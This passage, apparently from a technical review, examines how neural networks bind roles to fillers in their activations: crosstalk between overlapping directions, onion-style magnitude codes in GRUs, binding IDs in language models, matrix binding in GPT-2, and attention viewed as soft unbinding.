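### Measuring overlap in activation space

The angles between fitted role vectors can't measure how much the directions of role-filler pairs overlap, because a change of coordinates can alter those angles without changing any prediction. The full direction of a pair, W vec(f rᵀ), stays the same under such a change. For example, suppose the only filler is the number 1, W is the identity matrix, and the roles are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The pair directions are then the role vectors themselves, with a cosine of 0.6. A second fit could use the orthogonal roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a W with columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The pair directions and their cosine would be the same as before.

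If W preserves angles, the cosine between two role-filler pairs is the cosine between their fillers multiplied by the cosine between their roles. In the earlier example, the cosine is 0.4 between the vectors for cats and dogs and 0.6 between the roles, so it is 0.24 between "cats as subject" and "dogs as object". If the roles were orthogonal, the cosine between the pairs would be zero however similar the fillers were. If W does not preserve angles, the cosine can be higher or lower than this product, which is another reason to calculate the full directions.

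Cosines between full directions still need two corrections, one of which removes an ambiguity in the fit. If every sentence has a subject, adding the same vector to every subject's direction and subtracting it from the offset b changes the cosines but not the activations. Subtracting the average direction for each role removes this ambiguity. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg made a similar correction when they compared two sets of Othello probes, because adding the same vector to all three probes for a square leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

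The other correction is for scale. McCoy and colleagues cite a finding that a few entries in a language model's activations can dominate cosine similarity while having little effect on the model's behaviour. For instance, the directions (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10) have a cosine of 0.99, but dividing the third entry of each by 100 reduces the cosine to 0.01. McCoy and colleagues therefore standardised every entry to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before fitting.

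A more basic measure of overlap does not depend on how the activation's entries are scaled. If w is the vector of weights used to read one pair and d is the direction of another, then w·d is the amount by which the second pair changes the reading of the first. Rescaling an entry of the activation rescales the corresponding entry of d by the same factor and the corresponding weight by the inverse factor, so w·d stays the same. The cosine is the special case in which all directions have length 1 and each pair's own direction serves as its weights.

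### Leaks from readings and edits

Let the activation be h = b + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ, with one direction for each stored pair. After subtracting b, the reading for pair i is

wᵢ·dᵢ + (the sum of wᵢ·dⱼ over the other stored pairs)

The first term should be 1, and the rest is crosstalk. Now suppose a researcher replaces pair p with pair q by adding d_q − d_p to the activation. The reading for any other pair k changes by

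w_k·(d_q − d_p)

For example, suppose "spy as subject" adds 0.1 to the reading for "helped as verb", and "nurse as subject" adds 0.3. Changing the spy to a nurse then raises the reading by 0.2. In a sentence with a different verb, this could raise the reading from 0.4 to 0.6, above a threshold of 0.5.

This leak need not make the edit fail. If the network's activations are exact sums, the edited activation is identical to the one the network would have produced for the sentence about the nurse, so any crosstalk it passes to later layers also occurs in ordinary use. But if the two fitted directions have errors e_p and e_q, the edit adds to the reading a term, w_k·(e_q − e_p), that no natural input would have produced. Multiplying the edit by a strength α to make sure it takes effect also multiplies every leak by α.

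The Othello edits leak by construction. To change the disc on square s, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg add rₛ(f_new − f_old)ᵀ to the decoded grid. Their probe reads colour c on another square t by multiplying the grid by rₜ and f_c, so this reading changes by

(rₜ·rₛ)((f_new − f_old)·f_c)

It would stay the same for every t only if the square vectors were orthogonal, which is impossible for 64 vectors with 52 entries each. Adjacent squares also tend to have similar vectors, so changing one disc shifts the readings of neighbouring squares in the same direction.

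OthelloGPT's predicted moves nevertheless matched the altered boards almost perfectly, which suggests that it tolerates leaks of this size. The evaluation may have made this match easier to achieve, because Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg tried ten strengths, from 0.25 to 2.5, for each edit on each test board, and every combination of strengths when they made several edits at once. For many boards, one of those strengths may have been large enough to change the target square but too small to disturb another. Using one strength for all boards would be a stricter test.

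McCoy and colleagues' mismatched edits to GPT-OSS can be used to measure overlap in a language model. An edit that moves an adjective in one kind of sentence can work in another kind only if GPT-OSS hardly distinguishes the two changes of grammatical position. The mismatched edits almost always failed with prepositional phrases. The table gives their success rates with relative clauses, which modify either the subject ("The miner who the careful professor stops advises the ambassador") or the object ("The miner stops the careful professor who advises the ambassador").

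| Task and direction of the move | Object-clause edit on a subject-clause sentence | Subject-clause edit on an object-clause sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, adjective moves later | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Passive, adjective moves earlier | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Present tense, adjective moves later | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Present tense, adjective moves earlier | 0.39 | 0.61 |

In some of these cases the two changes evidently have a lot in common. But cosine similarity alone can't explain the whole table, because it is symmetric and the second row has 0.53 one way and 0.07 the other. The outcome must also depend on what else each sentence contains and on how close the relevant readings are to changing GPT-OSS's answer.

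### Crosstalk that helps

Crosstalk is harmful when items occur independently, and a network should then reduce it as far as its width allows. But items in real text are correlated, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can benefit from overlap in that case.

They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words, and cut the text into 1.8 million samples of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Each sample became a list x of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which words appeared. They then trained autoencoders to compress x to m numbers and reconstruct it as

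ReLU(DᵀDx + c)

where the columns of D are the word directions and c is a list of offsets. Before the ReLU, the reconstruction of word i is

|dᵢ|²xᵢ + (the sum of (dᵢ·dⱼ)xⱼ over the other words) + cᵢ

The sum in the middle is crosstalk. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" often appear together. If their directions point partly the same way, "December" adds to the reconstruction of "Christmas", usually when "Christmas" is present. The direction for "Christmas" can then be shorter, because overlapping features such as "December" contribute the rest of its reconstructed value.

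The overlapping arrangement needs much smaller weights. It keeps the m dimensions in which the word lists vary most and discards the others, as an autoencoder without the ReLU learns to do. DᵀD is then a projection onto m dimensions, so the squared lengths of the directions add up to m. If each word is instead read from its own direction, with the ReLU removing the crosstalk, every direction needs a length of about 1, and the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. At m = 1,000, the overlapping arrangement's sum is about a tenth of that. *Weight decay*, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the overlapping arrangement. So does a narrow bottleneck, because it leaves too few dimensions to treat words separately.

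Prieto and colleagues first demonstrated this with 12 artificial features arranged in a ring, each correlated with its neighbours. For m below 6, the autoencoder with a ReLU placed the features in a circle that matched their correlations. From m = 6 to m = 10, it placed them in opposite pairs, as in the toy models from 2022. At m = 12, it gave each feature its own orthogonal direction.

In the Wikipedia data, words with related meanings formed distinct clusters at m = 200. The clusters were weaker at m = 800 but reappeared when training included weight decay. At m = 1,000, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months appear together more often in the text. For example, "January" appears with "December" and "February" more often than with "August". The directions for seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" point towards those of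 the months they accompany. When all twelve months appear together, as in a calendar, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel, which prevents a false reading of that word.

The strongest example is "Beatles". When it is the only word in the input, the autoencoder barely reconstructs it. In real samples, which usually contain related words such as the band members' surnames, the reconstruction explains over half of the variance. Context improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the validation samples containing the word. If the related words appear without "Beatles", the negative offset and the ReLU usually prevent a false positive.

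Rarer words depend more on the nonlinear step. At m = 800, a linear decoder could explain at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear decoder, and the remaining 5,405 apparently did not reach it with either decoder.

These models are small autoencoders, but researchers have found similar clusters and a circle of months in language models. A circle alone does not show that a network is exploiting correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers on a clock face, using data in which no two numbers were correlated, and it still arranged the numbers in a circle because the calculation uses sines and cosines.

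The word lists are also an extreme case for a role-filler account, since every word has the same role and many are present at once. In a sentence with one subject, the vectors for "cats" and "dogs" can be close together without causing crosstalk between roles. Their closeness only reduces the margin for cleanup. Helpful crosstalk of the kind Prieto and colleagues describe would require overlap between role-filler pairs with different roles, such as "doctor as subject" and "patient as object".

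### Unusual combinations

Help from context depends on the context being typical. Suppose there are three features, and in the training data the third always equals the first plus the second. The data then vary in only two dimensions, and a linear autoencoder with m = 2 reconstructs all three features exactly. Its projection is

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of 1 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
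| Reading of 2 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Reading of 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

When features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, the readings are 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 for feature 1, −1/3 + 1/3 = 0 for feature 2, and 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 for feature 3. All three are correct, but a third of the reading for features 1 and 3 is crosstalk. If feature 1 appears alone, which never happened in training, the same reader returns (2/3, −1/3, 1/3).

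The result is worse when features 1 and 2 are active without feature 3. The readings are (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), so thresholding at 1/2 marks only feature 3 as present, although it is absent. No decoder can distinguish this input from feature 3 alone, because the direction of feature 3 is the sum of the other two and both inputs therefore produce the same activation.

The average error on training data does not reveal this. If an input differs from the usual pattern by a vector δ, the error is the part of δ that lies in the discarded dimensions. On training data, the average squared error is the variance in those dimensions, which is zero in this example. When feature 1 appears alone with strength s, the error has length 0.58s, which grows without limit as s increases. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that crosstalk no longer lines up properly with the signal when correlations in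 a test sample deviate from those in training.

The average-case capacity results don't carry over to learned directions that overlap and correlate. Training can make crosstalk helpful for common feature combinations and harmful for rare ones, so a low error rate on ordinary text doesn't guarantee a low error rate on unusual sentences.

Crowding and correlation are connected. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the items, which records how they vary together in training. If there is no noise, the linear reader with the smallest average squared error is

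R = ΣDᵀ(DΣDᵀ)⁺

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. If the directions are linearly independent and no item is perfectly predictable from the others, Σ cancels and the rows of R are dual vectors. The reader is then exact for every combination, including those that never occurred in training. If the directions are dependent, Σ remains, and the reading of an item depends on which others usually accompany it. Noise brings back some of this dependence even when there is enough room.

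### What language models do with unusual combinations

Two of the sentence studies, one by Zhang and McCoy and the other by McCoy and colleagues, provide some reassurance. Both combined subjects, verbs and objects freely, so their sentences largely lacked any correlations the models had learned from ordinary text, yet decoders still recovered the words well. However, the decoders were trained on the same free combinations, so the results show that the information is present but not whether the model's own later layers would read it correctly. Both groups also chose verbs for which any occupation would make a sensible subject or object, so they did not test sentences that would be unlikely in ordinary text.

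GPT-OSS's own answers are better evidence. The digits in its arithmetic problems, the letters in its Python lists and the words in its sentences came in arbitrary combinations. It was correct more than 96 per cent of the time on four of McCoy and colleagues' six tasks, 94 per cent on passives and 76 per cent on syllogisms. So on most of these tasks it did not depend on words appearing in their usual combinations. But it also did not have to recover everything from one vector holding many items, because a Transformer can use the activation of each earlier token, and GPT-OSS keeps a word's identity mostly in that word's own activation.

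The tests with withheld pairs leave those pairs out of the fit, but not out of the network's training. Zhang and McCoy's results still show that explained variance is a poor guide to accuracy on lists with withheld pairs, since a small part of the activation can determine whether the decoder gets them right. For an LSTM that copies lists, R² fell only from 0.995 to 0.988 on such lists, but substitution accuracy fell from 100 to 96.3 per cent. For a simple recurrent network that reverses lists, R² was only 0.82 on such lists, but accuracy was 100 per cent.

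When the pair is new to the network itself, errors are common. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training never gives the new pair a suitable vector. Another possible explanation is that the network stores the pair correctly, but its later layers depend on helpful crosstalk from items that are missing. Inserting the vector that a systematic fit predicts for the new pair could distinguish these explanations. If the network then answers correctly, the stored vector was at fault. If it still fails, the problem is more likely in how later layers read the vector.

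Evidence about how much features overlap in language models is mostly indirect. Liu and colleagues studied comparisons of two networks based on the similarity of their activations. If both networks contain the same n features but assign them independent random directions in m dimensions, the expected similarity score is roughly m/(m + n), or about 0.2 with four features per dimension. In pretrained vision and language models, they found higher similarity between the coefficients of sparse autoencoders than between the raw activations, as they would expect if features overlap. The comparison does not show which features overlap or by how much, and the theory assumes uncorrelated features.

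### Correcting a known overlap

When the overlap between directions is known, dual vectors remove crosstalk completely, even between words with related meanings, as long as the direction being read is not a weighted sum of the others that may be present. But they amplify noise when that direction is close to such a sum, which is most likely in clusters of related words.

Accurate linear decoding does not prove that a dual exists. Prieto and colleagues trained a separate linear decoder for the months and found an R² of 0.98, even though no two months had orthogonal directions. But they fitted the decoder to ordinary text, so it could also use the correlations. In the three-feature example, a linear decoder has an R² of 1 for every feature and still misreads feature 1 when it appears alone. Testing each month by itself, or in combinations that rarely occur, would show whether the decoder had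 separated them.

Calculating dual vectors corrects only the researcher's readings, because the network's later layers still use the weights they learned. To edit an activation, the researcher can look for a change that alters the target reading and leaves a chosen set of other readings unchanged. Such a change exists if the weight vectors for all these readings are linearly independent. But if changing the corresponding word in the input would normally alter some of those other readings too, the edit creates an activation that no input would produce.

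Sparse recovery can identify a few active items even when the directions are dependent. It selects the values with the smallest total size, which can be the wrong ones when features are correlated. The table compares it with the reader tuned to the correlation in the three-feature code.

| True values | Did this occur in training? | Reader tuned to the correlation | Sparse recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
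| (1, 0, 1) | Yes | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| (1, 1, 2) | Yes | (1, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 3) |
| (1, 0, 0) | No | (2/3, −1/3, 1/3) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | No | (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) | (0, 0, 1) |

Sparse recovery corrects the reading of feature 1 alone but misreads an input that the tuned reader handles perfectly. Both methods fail in the last row. Sparse recovery is guaranteed to work only if different sparse combinations produce clearly different activations, which is not the case here. Liu and colleagues note that some error is unavoidable when such conditions fail, and they count this as a real difference in what a network represents. Directions that training has drawn together because their words occur together are less likely than random ones to meet these conditions, and the combinations that get confused will tend to involve related words.

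When two inputs produce the same activation, any decoder must give the same answer for both. If it must output one of the two inputs, it makes the fewest mistakes on ordinary text by always choosing the more common one, so it is wrong whenever the rarer one occurs.

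## Learned codes that are not tensor products

Most of the fits, probes and edits so far treat an activation as a sum of role-filler terms and use linear unbinding to recover a filler. Researchers have also described networks that mark position by size, arrange features on curves, attach tags to separate tokens or give each role its own matrix. Some of these codes are tensor products with unusual roles, but a linear readout still can't recover their fillers.

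### Positions marked by scale

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat lists of up to nine symbols from a set of 30. Each network reads the whole list, then outputs one symbol at a time and receives each output as its next input. Even the smallest networks, with widths of 48 and 64, repeated at least 95 per cent of lists correctly.

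A toy model in the paper illustrates the code that the small networks seem to use. Each symbol has one vector, whatever its position, and the position sets a scale that shrinks along the list:

h = x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.4 and the symbols a, b and c have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The list b, c, b becomes h = (0, 1.16, 0.4). The largest entry belongs to b, so the decoder outputs b and subtracts its vector, which leaves (0, 0.16, 0.4). The largest entry now belongs to c, so the decoder outputs c and subtracts 0.4 times its vector. This leaves (0, 0.16, 0), so the last symbol is b. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation* because the decoder peels off one layer to reach the next. With these vectors, it works whenever γ is below 0.5, because the scales of all later symbols then add up to less than the scale of the current one.

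The toy equation is a tensor product representation whose role vectors are the single numbers 1, 0.4 and 0.16. These vectors are all multiples of each other, so no role has a dual. Linear unbinding can only multiply h by a number, which gives the same mixture of b and c for every position. The decoder can still recover the list because it has the set of possible symbols and takes nonlinear steps.

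To find out which code the GRUs used, Csordás and colleagues edited their activations in three ways. One procedure looks for a rotation after which every position has entries of its own, then copies those entries from another list's activation. A variant reserves entries for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The onion edit instead adds a scaled difference of symbol vectors,

h′ = h + sⱼ\*(x_new − x_old)

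where sⱼ contains one scale for each entry of the activation. This is the earlier edit of a single role-filler pair, with elementwise multiplication as the binding. The table compares the accuracy of these edits with that of two probes.

| Width | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit one position's entries | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Edit entries for neighbouring pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
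| Onion edit | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Probe that peels off symbols in turn | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The onion edit also works at the largest widths, where each position has its own subspace. Its scales can differ between entries, so it can approximate separate subspaces fairly well. The best evidence for a magnitude code therefore comes from widths 48 and 64, where the onion edit works and both kinds of subspace edit fail.

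Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks adopt this code because they lack room for a separate direction for every symbol in every position. That can't be the whole reason, because when they trained GRUs of width 64 that did not receive their own outputs as inputs, a linear probe read the lists with 89 per cent accuracy. Fillers can share dimensions, so nine positions with seven dimensions each would fit into 64. Feedback from earlier outputs makes peeling possible, and the networks that received this feedback used it for peeling.

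### Why a tensor fit can succeed where a probe fails

Zhang and McCoy studied a GRU that reverses lists. A tensor fit had almost perfect substitution accuracy, although linear probes often decoded the first number incorrectly. Zhang and McCoy argue that tensors can therefore capture codes like the one Csordás and colleagues found.

The results are compatible because the GRU's decoder also uses its earlier outputs when it reads the fitted activation, while a linear probe has to recover each number in a single step.

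The probe errors also follow the order that a magnitude code would produce. The reversing GRU outputs the sixth number first, and the probe accuracies from the sixth position back to the first are 100, 100, 98, 92, 86 and 59 per cent. In the copying GRU, which outputs the first number first, the probe is least accurate at the fifth and sixth positions. Even if exact duals exist, a probe needs a long weight vector to read a binding with a small scale, and that vector magnifies everything the fit leaves out. Comparing the lengths of the fitted directions for different positions would test this explanation.

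Another test for a pure magnitude code is how many entries each role vector needs for a good fit, since such a code needs only one. The 2018 fits to a digit-reversing network worked well only with six, so that network did more than rescale one set of digit vectors. However, a magnitude code can also need several entries if different entries of the activation shrink at different rates.

Csordás and colleagues studied only small GRUs on one task, and they did not test their suspicion that Transformers might learn similar codes. An onion representation suits only tasks that use the items in order. Numerical precision limits how long a sequence it can store, because at γ = 0.4 the ninth symbol has a scale of 0.0007. The GRUs still worked with 16-bit numbers, perhaps because many entries stored redundant copies.

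### Features on a curve

Csordás and colleagues credit Engels and colleagues (2024) with showing that some features are irreducibly multi-dimensional. The circles for days and months are examples.

A filler in a tensor product is a vector, so it can be a point on a circle. For example, day k can have the filler vector (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), with one day bound to "departure" and another to "return". If the two role vectors are linearly independent, unbinding with the dual of "departure" recovers that day's point exactly, even though the seven days share two dimensions. Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, so cleanup to the nearest day corrects any error shorter than 0.43. For twelve months on the same circle, the limit is 0.26.

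Storing two days in one role causes more problems than storing two unrelated vectors. Monday plus Wednesday equals about 1.25 times Tuesday, so cleanup returns Tuesday, which was never stored. Opposite months, such as January and July, sum to zero.

A tensor product restricts how a curve may change between roles. Each role applies one linear map to all the fillers, so a circle in one role can become an ellipse or a line in another, but not a figure of eight. One could test this by fitting a model that confines the fillers to a plane and lets each role also add a constant vector. The positions of three days of the week in a new role then determine the positions of the other four, and predicting those four correctly would support a shared circle. With seven filler dimensions, the fit could place each day anywhere, so its success would not be evidence about the curve.

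For quantities such as the time of day, a fit should also predict values between those in its data. McCoy and colleagues used only discrete fillers and roles. They note that the formalism also allows continuous ones and weighted blends of several fillers in one role, but they have not tested either.

Looking at one direction at a time can hide such a shape. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg point to a Transformer trained on multi-digit multiplication, in which the digits seem to have linear directions but form a pentagonal prism. Its ten corners fit in three dimensions. If GPT-OSS stored digits this way, the seven digits that McCoy and colleagues kept in each position would normally be enough to predict the three they withheld, and the failed arithmetic test would need another explanation.

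### Tags on separate tokens

The simplest alternative to multiplication is to add a role vector to a filler vector as a tag. Within one summed activation this loses the pairing, because

(cats + subject) + (dogs + object) = (dogs + subject) + (cats + object)

A reader can tell only that cats, dogs, a subject and an object are present.

A network avoids this loss by keeping the tagged vectors separate. Suppose four tokens in "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" have the activations Pete + t₁, jam + t₁, Ann + t₂ and pie + t₂. Swapping the foods gives Pete + t₁, pie + t₁, Ann + t₂ and jam + t₂. The four vectors still have the same sum, but jam now has the tag t₂ instead of t₁. To answer "Who loves pie?", a model can find the token for pie, read its tag, and look for a person with the same tag.

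Keeping the vectors apart supplies the multiplication that addition lacks. If we write the activations side by side as the columns of a grid, then

grid = (Pete + t₁)e₁ᵀ + (jam + t₁)e₂ᵀ + (Ann + t₂)e₃ᵀ + (pie + t₂)e₄ᵀ

where eⱼ has a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. This is a tensor product representation with token positions as orthogonal roles. Unbinding a position returns a word plus its tag. Finding the word's partner takes a second step, which compares tags across positions.

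*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2024) gives evidence for such tags in language models and calls them *binding IDs*. Its causal experiments found ID vectors at the positions of both the entities and their attributes. These vectors form a subspace and often work across tasks. A workshop version of the paper reports the mechanism in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model. The argument relies on two properties. Factorizability means that an activation taken from another context brings its entity or attribute with it. Position independence means that swapping the positions of the two entity activations does not change which attribute the model assigns to each entity, so the assignment must depend on something inside the activations.

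Changing an entity's tag can distinguish addition from a tensor product. With additive tags, moving any entity from t₁ to t₂ adds the same vector, t₂ − t₁. With a tensor product, the change is W vec(f(r₂ − r₁)ᵀ), which depends on the filler f. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes such an experiment. The procedure averages the activation at the query over many prompts for each ID, subtracts one average and adds the other, and checks whether the model gives the other entity's attribute. It estimates the averages on half of the entities and tests them on the rest. Success would show that a common shift is enough to change the answer. It would not rule out a tensor product, whose shifts also have a common part if all the filler vectors share a component. Distinguishing the two would require checking whether a shift calculated for each entity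 works better than the average.

Additive tags can fail when one token takes part in two relations. If Alice prepares some food and Bob consumes it, adding "Alice", "prepares", "Bob" and "consumes" to the activation at "food" does not record who did which. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that open models struggle to hold two such bindings on one token, while frontier models can do it. Frontier models may use numbered slots, with vectors for "Alice in slot 0" and "prepares in slot 0", or they may put one relation on "food" and the other on the next token, which avoids storing both on one token. *Slot Machines* also notes Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the ID vector on "food" differs partly between "Alice prepares food" and "Alice consumes food". The tag thus depends on the verb as well as the person, and a vector specific to that combination could distinguish the two relations.

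### How language models retrieve a bound entity

Later work has examined what information the tags carry. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reviews evidence for *order IDs*, which number the groups in a text from first to last. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), earlier analyses found that this information forms on the entity tokens in the middle layers and then moves to the final token, where the model uses it to retrieve the answer.

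*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) showed that order alone is not enough to retrieve entities from long lists. The paper compared three possible retrieval mechanisms by copying the final token's activation from a second prompt into the original. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. Without the copy, the answer to the original prompt is tea. The table shows the answer each mechanism predicts after the copy.

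| Mechanism | What the copied activation holds | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The number of the queried pair, 2 | jam |
| Lexical | The queried name, Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer, pie | pie |

They ran such tests on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using ten tasks. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers, and many of the others came from groups near the indicated position. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms gave a sharper signal there.

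Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for the score of group i:

score = w_pos · (a bell curve centred on the positional index) + w_lex · [i is the lexical index] + w_ref · [i is the reflexive index]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The width of the bell curve depends on the position, and the lexical and reflexive weights depend on their own indices. On one of the tasks, the formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's output probabilities, where 1 means identical. Using position alone gave 0.44, worse than treating all groups as equally likely. Replacing the bell curve in the full formula with a single exact position reduced the similarity to 0.85.

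The reflexive mechanism makes sense given that a language model's attention can only draw on the current and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't contain "tea", which comes later, so it can't serve as a lexical match for the question "Who loves tea?". An earlier step must find Tim and leave a pointer to him. Dropping the reflexive term from the formula reduced the similarity from 0.95 to 0.69 when the answer came first in its group, but only from 0.94 to 0.92 when it came last.

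A pointer to "pie" is hard to tell apart from the answer "pie", so Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the copy with an answer, "cod", that did not occur in the original prompt. When they copied the activation at the layer just before retrieval, the model did not output "cod", because the original prompt contained no "cod" for the pointer to refer to. When they copied it one layer later, the model did output "cod", so by then the activation held the answer itself.

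These results make it harder to choose roles. If neighbouring order IDs have similar vectors, one would expect a bell curve around the right group, and unbinding with an ID would return a mixture of neighbours. The lexical mechanism uses one entity as the address of another, so the same word can be a filler for one question and a role for the next. A pointer is not bound to anything in the activation that holds it, so unbinding there would at best return an address instead of the answer. Wattenberg and Viégas foresaw this problem with ID vectors. A network that stores information by reference may have features with no meaning in terms of its inputs or outputs.

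### A matrix for each role

A code that gives each role its own matrix Aⱼ is a linearly transformed tensor product if the role vectors have enough entries. When they have d_r entries, each Aⱼ is a weighted sum of d_r shared matrices. The role vectors therefore need at least as many entries as the dimension of the space spanned by the matrices Aⱼ. This dimension varies greatly between schemes.

| Matrices | Role entries needed for n positions |
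|---|---|
| One matrix at n different scales | 1 |
| Rotations of a plane by n different angles | 2 at most |
| Diagonal matrices, as in elementwise multiplication | Up to n or the width, whichever is smaller |
| n unrelated matrices | Generally n |

When a code represents each position by a rotation through an angle θ, the role vector needs only two entries, (cos θ, sin θ), because the rotation equals cos θ times the identity plus sin θ times a quarter turn. With three or more positions, these role vectors are linearly dependent, so exact unbinding fails.

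Matrix binding stops being a tensor product when the matrix for one filler depends on the other fillers, or when a nonlinear function acts on the finished sum. Dividing an activation by its length is a simple example of the second case, because the contribution of a filler such as "cats" then depends on what else is present. A test is to replace one filler with the same alternative in several contexts. If the code is a tensor product with fixed roles, the activation changes by the same vector each time.

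Attention layers resemble matrix binding because they multiply information from other tokens by learned matrices and add the result to the current activation. Wattenberg and Viégas list three differences: a Transformer also applies nonlinear functions, the matrix of a single attention head has low rank, and the matrices of different heads are not guaranteed to be nearly orthogonal. A low-rank matrix discards part of each filler, and later unbinding cannot restore it.

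They also describe how matrix binding could mislead someone trying to control a model. Suppose a layer replaces each token's activation t with t + At_prev, where A is a matrix and t_prev is the previous token's activation, and suppose v is a feature direction for toxic content. A researcher who trains a probe only on harmless final words finds the direction Av, which indicates that the previous word was toxic. To make the next word less toxic, the best edit might be to subtract different amounts of v and Av. The example is hypothetical, but it would explain why some researchers have found that the best direction for prediction is not the best one for steering.

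### The evidence from GPT-2

In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024), Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues looked for matrix binding in the weights of GPT-2 small. They multiplied the word embeddings, attention matrices and output matrices by their own transposes and found that the products were close to diagonal. The columns are therefore nearly orthogonal, so multiplying by the transpose approximately reverses multiplication by the original matrix. Unbinding of this kind requires near-orthogonality, but near-orthogonality is weak evidence that GPT-2 binds anything, because the columns of an untrained random matrix are also nearly orthogonal. With 768 rows, the width of GPT-2 small, their cosines are typically only about 0.04.

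Their other main test compared the input weights of individual neurons with plain sums of word embeddings. A greedy search found a sum with a cosine of at least 0.5 for more than 80 per cent of first-layer neurons. In the middle layers, where the sums could also include output vectors from earlier layers, it found one with a cosine of at least 0.3 for 30 to 50 per cent of neurons.

Such cosines can arise by chance when the search has many vectors to choose from. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the 40 closest of 50,000 random vectors have an average cosine of 0.12 with it, but their sum has a cosine of about 0.6. Knittel and colleagues used a more restricted search, and real embeddings form clusters, so the chance level for GPT-2 will differ. The words in the sums are stronger evidence than the cosines. The words for one neuron, with a cosine of 0.69, were mostly men's first names,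 which a chance match would not produce.

Knittel and colleagues also used the weights to trace a small circuit that seemed to promote the word "to" after certain words. Setting one of its neurons to zero made "to" less likely after "In relation" but not after "I was listening". The experiments support the view that layers pass information as sums of nearly orthogonal vectors. They give less support to binding, because a neuron that responds to a sum of names only detects which words are present. A direct test of binding would be to swap two fillers between the packages that different matrices are supposed to create, and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

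### Attention as unbinding

Knittel and colleagues interpret an attention head as unbinding vectors, summing a selection of them and binding the result again. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) develops this into a general proposal that treats keys as roles, values as fillers and attention as "soft" unbinding.

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. Its output is a weighted average of the values at the current and earlier tokens, with larger weights where the key has a larger dot product with the current query q. If the weights were the dot products themselves, the output would be

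v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)q

This is the formula for unbinding, with q in place of the dual vector. Real heads instead apply softmax, which exponentiates the scores and scales them to add up to 1.

Softmax attention can retrieve values in cases where linear unbinding fails. The keys (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) are linearly dependent, so they have no set of duals. With the query (20, 0), the scores are 20, 12 and 0, and the first value gets more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. A query equal to 20 times either of the other keys gives the matching value about 98 per cent. If all the keys have length 1 and differ from one another, a long enough query can put nearly all the weight on any one of them. The earlier impossibility result does not apply because attention keeps the keys and values at separate tokens and never adds their bindings into one grid.

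Attention also differs from tensor unbinding in two cases that an experiment could test. If two tokens have the same key, an attention head returns the average of their values, while unbinding returns the sum. Unbinding with a vector orthogonal to all the filled roles returns zero, but when a head's query matches no key, its attention weights still sum to one, so it returns a mixture of unrelated values unless it can attend to a token whose value is close to zero.

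According to Dhayalkar, attention comes closest to unbinding when keys are nearly orthogonal, a few tokens get most of the attention weight, and normalization keeps the geometry consistent. Dhayalkar acknowledges that real models often violate these conditions, and suggests that the resulting interference explains why those models confuse variables. The three-key example shows that near-orthogonality helps but is not necessary.

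The proposal is a conceptual synthesis, and its central equation holds for every attention head, including one that looks up unrelated facts. It becomes an empirical claim only when it specifies that keys carry roles and values carry fillers. The retrieval experiments partly support this claim, because models use order information as an address. But the lexical mechanism uses a word's content as the address, and in long lists models combine both kinds of address. A stronger test would change only the role information in a token's key, leave its value unchanged, and check whether the model assigns the same filler to a different role.
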